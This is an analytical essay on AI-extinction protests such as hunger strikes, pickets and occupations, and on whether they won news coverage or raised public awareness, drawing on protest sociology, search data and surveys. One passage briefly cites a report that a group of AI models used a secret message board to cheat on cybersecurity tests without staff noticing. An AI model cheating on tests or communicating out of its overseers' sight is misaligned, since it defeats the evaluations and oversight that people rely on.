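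The coverage gave less space to physical suffering than one might expect. SFGATE's reporter described Reichstadter hunched in a wheeled walker, drinking water that a construction worker in the building had given him. Wilkins explained that his body was now burning fat. The San Francisco Standard reported Trazzi's fainting, but its longest scene was the FaceTime call, in which Reichstadter coached Sheremet on nutrition and then retold the biblical story of Sodom, a city God would have spared for the sake of ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

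Shadrach received less favorable coverage. ThePrint set out his argument fairly but compared his fears to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. It also reported that people commenting on his videos were more worried about his health than about AI. One told him that the fast wasn't working and that continuing would be irrational.

The headlines conveyed the risk of extinction less well than the articles did. Business Insider, Futurism, SFGATE, The San Francisco Standard and The Epoch Times all left it out of theirs. The Telegraph's headline, "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google", came closest to mentioning it, but made the strikers sound like cranks. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025) quotes a more serious passage from the Telegraph article, in which the reporter, Matthew Field, describes the fear that a self-improving AI might choose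 to eliminate humanity and notes that industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement have since put hundreds of billions into new models.

### Samin's prediction and Trazzi's reply

People who shared the strikers' fears disagreed about whether the strikes would help. *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter predicted that the fast would almost certainly attract notice only among people who already agreed. That prediction proved wrong within days, when Business Insider covered the strike. The commenter also reported the post to the moderators so that others would not copy the fast. This concern was better founded, since Trazzi, Sheremet and Shadrach all followed Reichstadter's example.

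Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, made a more careful case. He had spoken to Reichstadter before the strike and tried to understand how it was supposed to work, but was not convinced. Samin argued that a hunger strike succeeds when it has a just demand, organised supporters and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. He thought a few outsiders could not expect an AI company to give up its main business. They also could not count on publicity, because the American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely.

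Samin's second objection would apply even if the strikes drew publicity. He argued that the public needs to learn that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why they think so. People can't learn this from watching a hunger strike, which shows them how frightened the protester is. Those who don't already believe that AI calls for such measures may decide that only eccentrics worry about it. He also begged the strikers not to risk their lives, which he thought they could put to better use.

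Trazzi replied from the pavement outside Google DeepMind a few days into his fast. He thought the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter, because his own demand was one Hassabis could accept and was consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. Business Insider had already published two pieces, and he had given three interviews to journalists from major publications in the previous 24 hours. Employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support. Samin answered that he would somewhat change his mind if any of the stories went viral in the United States "with a good message". Trazzi suggested they look back at the end of the year.

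They also disagreed about how much sympathetic employees mattered. Trazzi said he had found some inside Google DeepMind, including a senior researcher, according to another participant in the discussion. Samin pointed out that some of the company's staff already considered extinction very likely and worked there anyway. Meeting a hunger striker might prompt them to raise the subject with colleagues, but he doubted it had changed anyone's mind. This is a fair objection to counting friendly conversations as a success, but it doesn't apply to a strike meant to start arguments inside the company, which Trazzi originally hoped the one at Anthropic would do.

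On 8 January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary and offered it as his best answer to Samin. The accompanying post, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), cites The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, along with support from employees. Two of those outlets are British, so they don't help meet a condition about the United States. Trazzi gives no viewing figures for the film. High figures would not have settled the matter, because YouTube viewers can be in any country, and a film that a protester makes about himself four months later is not a viral news story. Samin does not seem to have replied to the post.

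Samin's condition was not met. The strikes reached Americans through Business Insider, The Verge, Futurism and the San Francisco press, but no known story ran in a national US newspaper or on a US television network. Trazzi did not mention any story going viral, though he would have had every reason to if one had. The strikes also won no concessions, as Samin had predicted.

Samin's fear that the strikes would marginalise the cause has less support. Most reporters who met the strikers took them seriously, explained their fears and cited the companies' own warnings in support, which is close to the "good message" he asked for. Some readers did react as he expected. After reading The Telegraph's story, Murrell wrote that experts doubt AI will wipe people out and that bias, job losses and deepfakes might be better reasons to protest. One X user quoted by ThePrint told the strikers to hold their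 breath and stomp their feet. But neither seems to have been open to the argument beforehand, and their comments don't show that the strikes put off anyone who was.

### Elliot Callender's strike, November 2026

On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He objects to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each version becomes better at making the next. Trazzi had described the same danger in Business Insider. Sky Parker joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and several people went without a meal on Thanksgiving in solidarity.

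According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Callender published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Anthropic could end the strike by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or by halting its AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender would also stop if a treaty were ratified, or if California or the federal government took emergency action. The other conditions depend on his circumstances or on wider events, and include a failure of his health and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours.

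The demand for a warning label is cleverer than any of the demands made in 2025. Anthropic could agree to it quickly without stopping any research, and TechSpot pointed out that the company had already given investors much the same warning in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Reporters also have to state the danger when they state the demand. TechSpot put "AI might kill everyone" in its headline, while none of the main American outlets had mentioned extinction in theirs the year before.

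Technology sites picked up the strike quickly but did little reporting of their own. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware published *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), and TechSpot also reported that the strike was on its third day. Callender was by then on his fifth day, so both stories were probably based on an update he had posted two days earlier. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), a short Gizmodo piece, got the day right but credited Tom's Hardware with spotting the story and referred to "someone going by the name Elliot Callender", which suggests that nobody at Gizmodo had spoken to him.

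Some details changed as outlets retold the story. Callender had written that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and Ferreira reasonably presented this as a threat. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) ("Activist fasts for third day outside Anthropic, demanding a warning about AI risks"), a Ukrainian rewrite of another site's report, said he did not want to go past 40 days because he wanted to spare the company bad publicity. It also said he would take his demand to OpenAI if Anthropic refused, whereas TechSpot reported that he would do so if Anthropic gave in.

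Mission Local published the first story that clearly involved a visit. Its photographer found Callender on day eight, holding a sign that turned the initials RSI into "Really Stupid Idea", and Pho's feature on the AI safety movement appeared on day ten, 2 December. By day ten of Reichstadter's fast, four outlets had interviewed him, and one of them, Business Insider, had also interviewed Trazzi. Some of the difference may be due to Thanksgiving week, when reporters are hard to find. Callender also had no simultaneous strike in London like the one that had helped make Reichstadter's an international story.

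## Why were some protests reported widely and others hardly at all?

Most protests on any subject go unreported, so the AI protests that made the news need more explaining than the ones that didn't. Police record demonstrations whether or not a reporter comes, so sociologists can search the news for each protest in police files and compare those that journalists covered with those they ignored.

### What makes a protest news

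*Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) examined media coverage of 3,065 demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991. More than half drew fewer than 25 people. The Washington Post covered 6.9% of the demonstrations, The New York Times 3.0% and national television 2.1%. The best predictors of coverage were the estimated size of the crowd and how much attention the media were already paying to the issue. Television coverage seemed to depend more on existing media attention in 1991 than in 1982.

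In *From the Street to the Screen*, Wouters compared 4,582 protests in Brussels police files from 2003 to 2010 with the evening news on the largest public and commercial Flemish channels. Only 11% got on air. For a protest that was average in other respects, the chance was 4.3% with fewer than 26 people and 51% with more than 5,000. Disruptive protests, meaning those with arrests, violence, or blocked traffic or entrances, had a 21% chance. Symbolic actions, such as farmers dumping milk to complain about its price, had a 17% chance and helped small groups most. Size and disruption also led to longer reports and a place in the headlines, but symbolic actions did not.

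*How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) covers a wider range of public events in Madison, Wisconsin, including parades and fun runs. The city's two newspapers mentioned 32% of 382 events from 1994. They mentioned 52% of the events that involved social or political conflict and 28% of the rest. Size mattered only at the extremes. The papers mentioned 7% of events with fewer than 16 people and 75% of those with 500 or more, but the rate was 28% or 29% for events of 20, 60 and 400 people. Oliver and Myers estimated many of these sizes because 59% of the police records gave no indication of them. Still, if other reporters behave the same way, it is less surprising that PauseAI got no more coverage for 60 people than for 20.

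The evidence on disruption is mixed. According to Wouters's review of earlier work, arrests helped protests get into newspapers in Swiss cities and in Minsk, but disorder did not help in Madison. Illegal demonstrations in Switzerland and protests without permits in Madison got less coverage, probably because they took reporters by surprise. Wouters also found that weekend protests got on television more easily because there was less competing news, though McCarthy and colleagues found no such advantage in Washington.

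Both findings may help explain why Stop AI's weekday blockades in autumn 2024 apparently went unreported, while television covered its Saturday blockade, which had been announced beforehand.

By these standards, the AI protests got news coverage fairly often. PauseAI lists 14 protests for 2023 and links to news stories about four of them, or 29%. The Brussels and Madison figures suggest a rate below 10% for the smallest protests. The comparison favors PauseAI because its count includes stories from any outlet in the world, while the sociologists searched only a few outlets.

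### The protest at a house linked to Altman

In July 2024 five people protested at the gates of a house on Lombard Street in San Francisco that a company filing linked to Sam Altman. Labour groups organised the protest, and three of the five gave speeches. The speakers wanted regulation of AI, protection for people who might lose their jobs to it, and payment for writers and artists whose work companies use to train it. One proposed turning technology companies into worker-owned cooperatives. Nobody seems to have mentioned extinction.

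An intern reporting for Local News Matters wrote the only known story about the protest. Steve Zeltzer, a labour journalist who spoke at the protest, promised more protests outside the house, perhaps as soon as the following month. If they took place, no known story covers them.

If the intern had been busy that day, the protest would have left almost no public trace. Anyone who finds protests by searching the news sees only those that a journalist chose to cover, and can learn the wrong lessons from them. In Wouters's data, unions organised about 12% of the protests in Brussels but 27% of those on the television news. Targeting Altman does not guarantee coverage, for example, though someone who knew only about the subpoena and the UCL protest might think it does. The Lombard Street protesters targeted him too and got little coverage. The difference is probably that Altman and an audience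 were present on the other two occasions.

### Scoring the AI protests

The table shows how the main actions score on six factors that the research suggests might matter. "New" means the tactic or setting was unusual for protests about AI at the time. "Disruption" is used in Wouters's sense. "Easy for reporters" means they had advance notice, were already there, or could turn up on any of several days. Coverage is "wide" if at least one outlet with a national or international audience ran a story. The last two rows cover actions against OpenAI in August 2026, when students occupied a lobby in Washington and costumed protesters entered an office in Bellevue, near Seattle.

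| Action | People | New | Disruptive | Famous person there | News peg | Easy for reporters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Brussels, May 2023 | 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| UCL, May 2023 | About 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| Several countries, October 2023 | Not known | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Not known | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Local |
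| OpenAI, February 2024 | Dozens | No | No | No | Yes | Not known | Wide |
| Westminster and elsewhere, May 2024 | About 20 in London | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| House linked to Altman, July 2024 | 5 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Local |
| OpenAI, three blockades, autumn 2024 | Not known | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not known | None found |
| Several countries, February 2025 | Not known | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Local |
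| OpenAI, chained doors, February 2025 | 3 or more | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Local |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 | 60 to 75 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Local |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | 4 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Wide |
| Subpoena, November 2025 | 1 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Wide |
| London march, February 2026 | About 300 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| OpenAI, Washington, August 2026 | Over 30 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Wide |
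| OpenAI, Bellevue, August 2026 | Not known | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Not known | Wide |

News pegs seem important. Seven of the ten actions with a peg got wide coverage, compared with two of the six without one. Those two were the hunger strikes and the subpoena, both of which were new. This agrees with what McCarthy and colleagues found in Washington, but the evidence is thin. If pegs made no difference, seven or more of the nine widely covered actions would still have had one about 18% of the time by chance. The scores also involve some hindsight, because stories about a protest usually mention its peg, while the peg of an unreported protest is easier to miss.

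Timing a protest to coincide with a news event does not always bring coverage, as at Bletchley Park, perhaps because protesters at a summit compete with ministers and company bosses for reporters' time.

Among protests of under about 100 people, turnout explains little of the difference in coverage. Disruption doesn't explain it either, since the autumn blockades were disruptive but got little coverage, and the hunger strikes were widely reported without being disruptive. Disruption might still help when reporters know about it in advance.

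Other factors occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Altman appears in public, reporters are usually there already, so nobody can tell from these cases whether his fame or their presence led to the coverage. Nearly every target was a famous company, which leaves no obscure one for comparison. The only large protest, the London march, also had a news peg (a timely event reporters could tie the story to). Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, and 16 actions are far too few to separate their effects.

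### Does a tactic wear out?

Journalists are taught that the unusual is news, which suggests that a tactic should get less coverage the more it is used. Hunger strikes fit this well, since reporters lost interest in the 2025 fasts after about two weeks and paid less attention to Elliot Callender's a year later. Repetition may also reduce coverage of ordinary pickets. Stop AI (2025) had been protesting at OpenAI for most of a year when, in July 2025, it sent out a press release a day before another protest there, with phone numbers for three cofounders and the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" No known news story resulted.

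Some evidence suggests that repeating an event can help it get coverage. In Madison, newspapers mentioned 63% of annual events and 27% of the others. Oliver and Myers explain that reporters can plan for annual events and prepare features to go with them. But annual events are often large, and a group that protests outside an office every few weeks is unlikely to benefit in the same way.

The technology site GeekWire covered a costumed protest by the climate group Troublemakers in Bellevue in August 2026. In October the group interrupted the opening panel of Seattle AI Week several times to object to new data centres, and the same reporter mentioned the disruption in the headline of *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week* (Bishop, 2026). The tactic, the place and the news hook were all new. One reporter's choices prove little, but they are consistent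 with the idea that editors lose interest in a repeated kind of protest before they lose interest in the group behind it.

### Do small protests prepare the ground for large ones?

PauseAI's supporters sometimes justify small protests as practice for bigger ones, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about this. Those in favour argue that a movement needs organisers in place before an alarming event makes the public receptive. They point to Germany, where a strong environmental movement turned the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident into mass protests, while the same accident led to very little protest in other countries.

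Sceptics of small protests argue that large protests often start large. They say that neither the campaign against SOPA, an American bill on online piracy, nor the demonstrations against a new railway station in Stuttgart followed months of tiny protests. They think that heavy media coverage comes before large protests, that a group that has not grown for many months probably won't, and that early failures may even make people slightly less receptive later. Defenders of small protests answer that Stuttgart's protesters could draw on decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany.

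AI protests became larger in 2026. That July, hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*, Mission Local). Either side could claim this as support, because by then AI was much bigger news and the groups had three years of practice. Who organised the protests matters more. About half of the London marchers came with Pull the Plug. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, helped to organise the Washington occupation, and Troublemakers is also a climate group. Their members had learnt to protest elsewhere. This supports the argument that large protests need earlier organising, but gives little reason to think that PauseAI's small protests provided it.

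### Is coverage easier to win once AI is in the news?

On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) is based on the organisers' statement and a police report. QuitGPT, whose name had appeared on signs at an OpenAI protest in March, co-organised the occupation. A student organiser, Raya Gupta, complained about jobs, clean water and technology companies' influence on elections, but did not mention extinction.

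Other outlets soon covered the story, including Pudhari News in India, which reported it in Marathi (*AI Protest in US*, 2026), and the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection (LaChance, *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists*, 2026).

AI was prominent that week. On the day of the occupation, The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice a group of models using a secret message board to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Four days later, protesters in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into OpenAI's Bellevue office and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The joke depended on the public having heard about models getting out of control, and few people would have understood it a year earlier. Bishop (2026) wrote in *Protesters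 dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* that the protest drew national attention.

Some of that attention was hostile. Five weeks later, Eastman (2026) mocked the protest, along with others in San Francisco and Poland, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* on Legal Insurrection. Costumes got the protesters noticed, which is consistent with Wouters's figures, but also made them easier to laugh at.

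Several routine protests also made the news in 2026. In March, protesters picketed OpenAI days after it announced a deal with the Pentagon. Local News Matters (2026) covered the picket, as did the technology newsletter Platformer in *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. In September, the local television station KTVU reported on a protest by only about two dozen people outside Dreamforce, a big technology conference, in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). KTVU's story on Stop AI the year before had involved chained doors and arrests. In October, the public radio station KQED covered a nationwide protest in *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

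The audience had probably become more receptive too. In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited by Fortune (2026), 26% of voters had positive views of AI and 46% had negative ones. Politics may also have helped in August, when the midterm elections were less than three months away and students held signs that read "OpenAI bought my Senator". Oliver and another colleague concluded in later work on Madison that institutional politics and political cycles shape newspaper coverage of protests.

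Other comparisons suggest the opposite. TIME and Wired covered a protest of about 20 people in Westminster in 2024, while a protest of similar size at Dreamforce in 2026 got a local television story. Callender's fast drew fewer reporters than Reichstadter's, although AI had become far more prominent, and the Brussels protest of February 2026 got no known coverage. Greater public interest in AI also leads to more protests, which makes each one less unusual.

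The apparent rise in coverage of small protests may partly be the Lombard Street problem again, because most of the 2026 protests described here are known only from news stories. Wilkins reported that the Washington occupation was one of many actions planned across more than 20 states that month. Checking how many of the others got into a newspaper would test the rise better than looking only at those that did.

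## Did the protests lead more people to search for AI risk or know about it?

Nobody has shown that any of the protests led more people to search for AI risk or know about it. The share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in August 2026, but the rise began before the protests, and the surveys are too small and too far apart to link it to a particular event. Search data are more frequent but harder to interpret, and the most relevant published analysis tracks the issue rather than the protest groups.

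### Searches for "AI extinction"

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, charted worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Search interest grew unevenly from a very low level and peaked in late May 2023. They attribute the peak to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had just published the statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed. PauseAI's first protests and the one at University College London took place in the two weeks before the statement. The protests may have added a few searches, but the statement, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed, is a much more likely cause of the peak.

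The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where PauseAI protested, had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". Summits usually make it hard to isolate a protest's effect, but here even the combined effect of the two was too small to stand out.

Trippenbach and colleagues then added "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" to the chart. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of three deaths that families or journalists linked to chatbots: a Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida in October 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine of California in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about Raine appeared in late August 2025. By then PauseAI had been protesting for more than two years and Stop AI had chained OpenAI's doors, with no visible rise in searches for the term.

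The chart is good evidence that no protest set off a large wave of searches for these particular terms, but weak evidence about anything smaller. The spike for "AI suicide" is so tall that searches for "AI regulation" could double and still look near zero. The chart could also miss searches worded differently, since someone who has just read about a hunger striker may type "will AI take over" or "superintelligence" rather than "AI extinction".

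Searches for "AI extinction" also had a smaller peak in August 2025, just before the hunger strikes. Trippenbach and colleagues call it incidental to the surge in "AI suicide" searches. That may be right, but their explanation rests only on timing, and they date the extinction peak to mid-August and the suicide stories to late August. If both dates are exact, the stories came too late to cause the peak.

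They also have an interest in the answer. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They argue that mobilising people around extinction has failed and that campaigners should talk about harms close to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to children. Search data in which a teenager's death has a larger effect than a summit suit that argument. They share the protesters' worry about catastrophe, and expect rules prompted by everyday harms, such as safety tests before release, to help against that too. They acknowledge that Google Trends is a limited proxy, since searches are volatile and react to news shocks, and would prefer repeated surveys or figures on donations and membership.

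The paper's survey is better evidence for the argument than the search data. It covered 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk ranked last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

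This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also tested what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, which is harder than making them curious. PauseAI wants both recruits and public awareness, and the result mainly concerns recruitment.

### Searches for the protest groups

No published study seems to report search figures for "PauseAI", "Stop AI" or "AI hunger strike", or Wikipedia page views, around any of the protests. People may still have looked the groups up, and searches by a few thousand people might not show up on a Google Trends chart.

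Neither PauseAI nor Trazzi has reported a sharp rise in searches after a protest, which is weak evidence that they didn't see one. Campaigners tend to publicise good numbers. PauseAI keeps a list of its press coverage, and Trazzi has named the outlets that covered his fast.

Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI would be easier to check, but flat page views would be weaker evidence than they once were that the protests didn't raise interest. According to ETCentric's *AI Search and Social Video Have Impact on Wikipedia Traffic* (2025), younger people increasingly find information through social video. Shadrach streamed his fast and Trazzi released his documentary on social video platforms. Viewers who learned about the danger there had little reason to look it up afterwards.

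### Why September 2025 is a poor test

The hunger strikes ought to be the easiest case to study, because they lasted for weeks and had known start dates. Unfortunately, they fell in one of the most crowded months for news about AI's dangers:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Likely effect on search data |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Stories about Adam Raine's death | Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" surge |
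| 1 September | Reichstadter begins his fast outside Anthropic | Unknown |
| 5 September | Trazzi begins his fast outside Google DeepMind | Unknown |
| 8 September | Business Insider's first story on the strikes | Unknown |
| 10 September | Charlie Kirk is killed | Other subjects' share of all searches may fall |
| 16 September | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes on sale | Searches for AI and extinction may rise |
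| About 30 September | Reichstadter ends his fast | Unknown |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the worst of these problems. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone, which is nearly the same message as the one on Reichstadter's chalkboard and in his statement. Either the book or his hunger strike could have led someone to search for "AI extinction" in the second half of September, and the book had a publisher's publicity campaign behind it. Reviews and interviews often run before publication, so the book could also have affected searches before the 16th.

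The baseline is also a problem. The Raine stories make any baseline that includes late August unusually high, which could hide a real effect of the strikes. Leaving out August means using a period earlier in the summer, which is worse.

On 5 June 2025 searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. They stayed high for eight weeks, then dropped back on 2 August to their earlier trend of slow growth. Nobody has established why. One suggested cause is a European Commission consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems, but it opened on 6 June, a day after the rise began, and was due to last only six weeks. Interest driven by news also tends to fade over days or weeks, whereas this rise ended almost overnight.

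Automated searches could produce that pattern. Google filters out most of them but leaves some in, because removing them all would tell the people running them that Google had noticed. A change in how Google processes its data might produce a similar pattern. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

Whatever caused the rise in searches for "AI safety", it began 25 days before PauseAI held its largest protest to that point, a mock trial outside Google DeepMind on 30 June. A comparison of July with May would show a large and lasting rise, which could be wrongly credited to the protest. Searches were lower in September than in July, so a comparison of those months could wrongly suggest that the hunger strikes had made people less interested.

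Comparing cities might help separate the effect of the Anthropic strike from that of the Raine stories and the book. The stories and the book were national and international news, while the San Francisco press covered the strike heavily. If searches for "AI extinction" rose more in San Francisco than in, say, Boston during the second week of September, the strike would be a reasonable explanation. But these searches are rare, and for a single city and week the random noise in Google's data would probably be as large as the effect. San Francisco also has many people who work in AI, and they would be more likely to look up the book.

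### How many people name AI as an extinction threat

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, has run the most useful surveys. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, from most to least probable. It counts people as aware if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they name only "technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures what people think of unprompted.

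Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results for all five waves, each with about 300 American adults. The standard errors in this table assume exactly 300 people in every wave:

| Survey | Named AI | Rise, in points | Standard error of the rise | Main protests since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 | 2.4 | None |
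| April 2024 | 15% | 3 | 2.8 | Brussels, Bletchley Park, OpenAI |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 | 3.2 | Westminster, chained doors, Google DeepMind, hunger strikes |
| August 2026 | 34% | 10 | 3.7 | London march |

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that luck in choosing respondents would produce if opinion had not changed. For two independent samples it is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

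For the rise from 15% to 24%, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/300 + 0.24 × 0.76/300), or about 3.2 points. The 9-point rise is 2.8 times as large. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that big, in either direction, in about one of every 200 pairs of surveys, so awareness almost certainly grew among the kind of people surveyed. The rise from 12% to 15% is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

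The formula can rule out an unlucky sample, but it can't show that the protests caused the rise, because much else happened in AI during the 20 months between the third and fourth surveys. If the Observatory had surveyed 30,000 people instead of 300, we could be more certain of the rise but still wouldn't know its cause.

Awareness rose by 5 points between December 2022 and April 2023, before PauseAI existed. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested at the time that news coverage following ChatGPT's release was responsible, and at least 80% of those surveyed in April 2023 had heard of the chatbot. Over the next twelve months PauseAI held its first protests on two continents, and awareness rose by only 3 points. If protests were an important cause, one would expect awareness to have risen more in that year than in the four months before it.

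Awareness then grew faster in 2026, at more than one point a month. Protests became larger that year, which is consistent with protests raising awareness, but AI also became far more capable and its failures made headlines. The Observatory attributes the latest rise to the speed of AI progress and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue. It presents this as a personal impression and does not mention protests, although it wants a pause and would have reason to welcome their success.

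The surveys have sources of error that their standard errors do not capture. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result, calls the method rough because some people do not take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. All the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. A commenter on the Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory does not appear to reweight its samples to match the population, so some of the rise could come from changes in who used Prolific between 2022 and 2026.

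The definition of awareness is also narrow. Someone who knows the argument about AI well but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely would name those three and count as unaware, while someone who half-remembers a film could write "AI" and count as aware. The series is best read as a measure of how readily AI comes to mind, which a protest might plausibly change.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans in the same month as the Observatory's second survey and likewise found that AI was not prominent among the threats people thought could cause extinction. But it estimated that 51% would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose one. Most supporters of a pause in 2023 therefore would not have named AI as an extinction threat unprompted. PauseAI could win support without increasing the number of people who would, and an increase need not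 bring it many new supporters.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. The Observatory published its 24% figure a month later. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Trippenbach and colleagues relied on polls that asked people directly about losing control of AI. The share who said they were concerned had held steady at about 60%, but more people could still have started thinking of the danger without being asked. People can also hear about AI risk repeatedly without ever searching for it.

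### What a single news story can do

If a protest raises awareness, it probably does so mostly through news stories. The Observatory tested how much one story can raise awareness, though none of the stories it used was about a protest.

In the first test, which Alexia Georgiadis carried out for the Existential Risk Observatory, 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50 named possible causes of extinction, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and answered again. The share who became more aware ranged from 26% to 64% across the groups and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

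The second test, in April 2023, tried seven new items on 50 Americans each. An Economist piece on how to stop AI "going rogue" raised awareness in 52% of its group. Interviews on CNN and CNBC and an essay by Yudkowsky in Time each raised it in 48%, and two Fox News items in about 30%. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, since more than 80% of participants trusted The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time to some degree, while fewer than two thirds trusted Fox News. But with 50 people in each group, the difference between 48% and 52% could easily be chance, and the gap between The Economist and Fox is only a little over two standard errors. The items also differed in length and subject. One of the Fox items was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, and it may have covered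 extinction less than the others did.

The Observatory counted people as more aware if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, so 40% does not mean that an extra 40% of readers began to name AI. People answered the same question again just after reading about AI and extinction, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to hear, and this may have influenced their answers. The study had no comparison group that read about something else. The Observatory also did not check whether the effect lasted, although it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

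Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran a stronger test, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about harms it already causes. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people misjudge AI, the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Headlines are closer than full articles to what most people see of a protest. Reporting on the 2025 hunger strikes usually left extinction out of the headline, so many people who scrolled past those stories would have missed the kind of warning that raised concern in the experiments.

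The Observatory's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many readers a protest would need to raise awareness. A generous assumption is that 40% of people who finish a story become aware of AI risk and half of those stay aware, or one reader in five. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so raising awareness by one percentage point means making 2.6 million more adults aware, which would take about 13 million people finishing a story. The 9-point rise between 2024 and 2025 would have taken about 117 million.

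The ten or so original stories about the hunger strikes are very unlikely to have had tens of millions of attentive readers. They could have influenced people indirectly, for instance if a reporter who met Reichstadter then wrote about AI risk for years, but there is no evidence of this. Given the estimate, protests are unlikely to have caused more than a small part of the rise in awareness up to December 2025.

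### How other movements tested their protests

Trazzi is more optimistic. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* he says that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressure comes from "getting some immediate attention, by coming every day". He thinks much of the public already agrees, based on polls and the attention paid to protests like his. If they do, raising awareness matters less to him than getting people to contact their representatives.

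Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that confrontational groups can make an issue more prominent and help the moderates who work on it. She cited Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. The comparison with AI protests is imperfect because insulation was an obscure subject before the blockades, while AI was already in the news every day. A blocked motorway also inconveniences thousands of people who have never heard of the cause, whereas Stop AI blocked a company's door on a Saturday.

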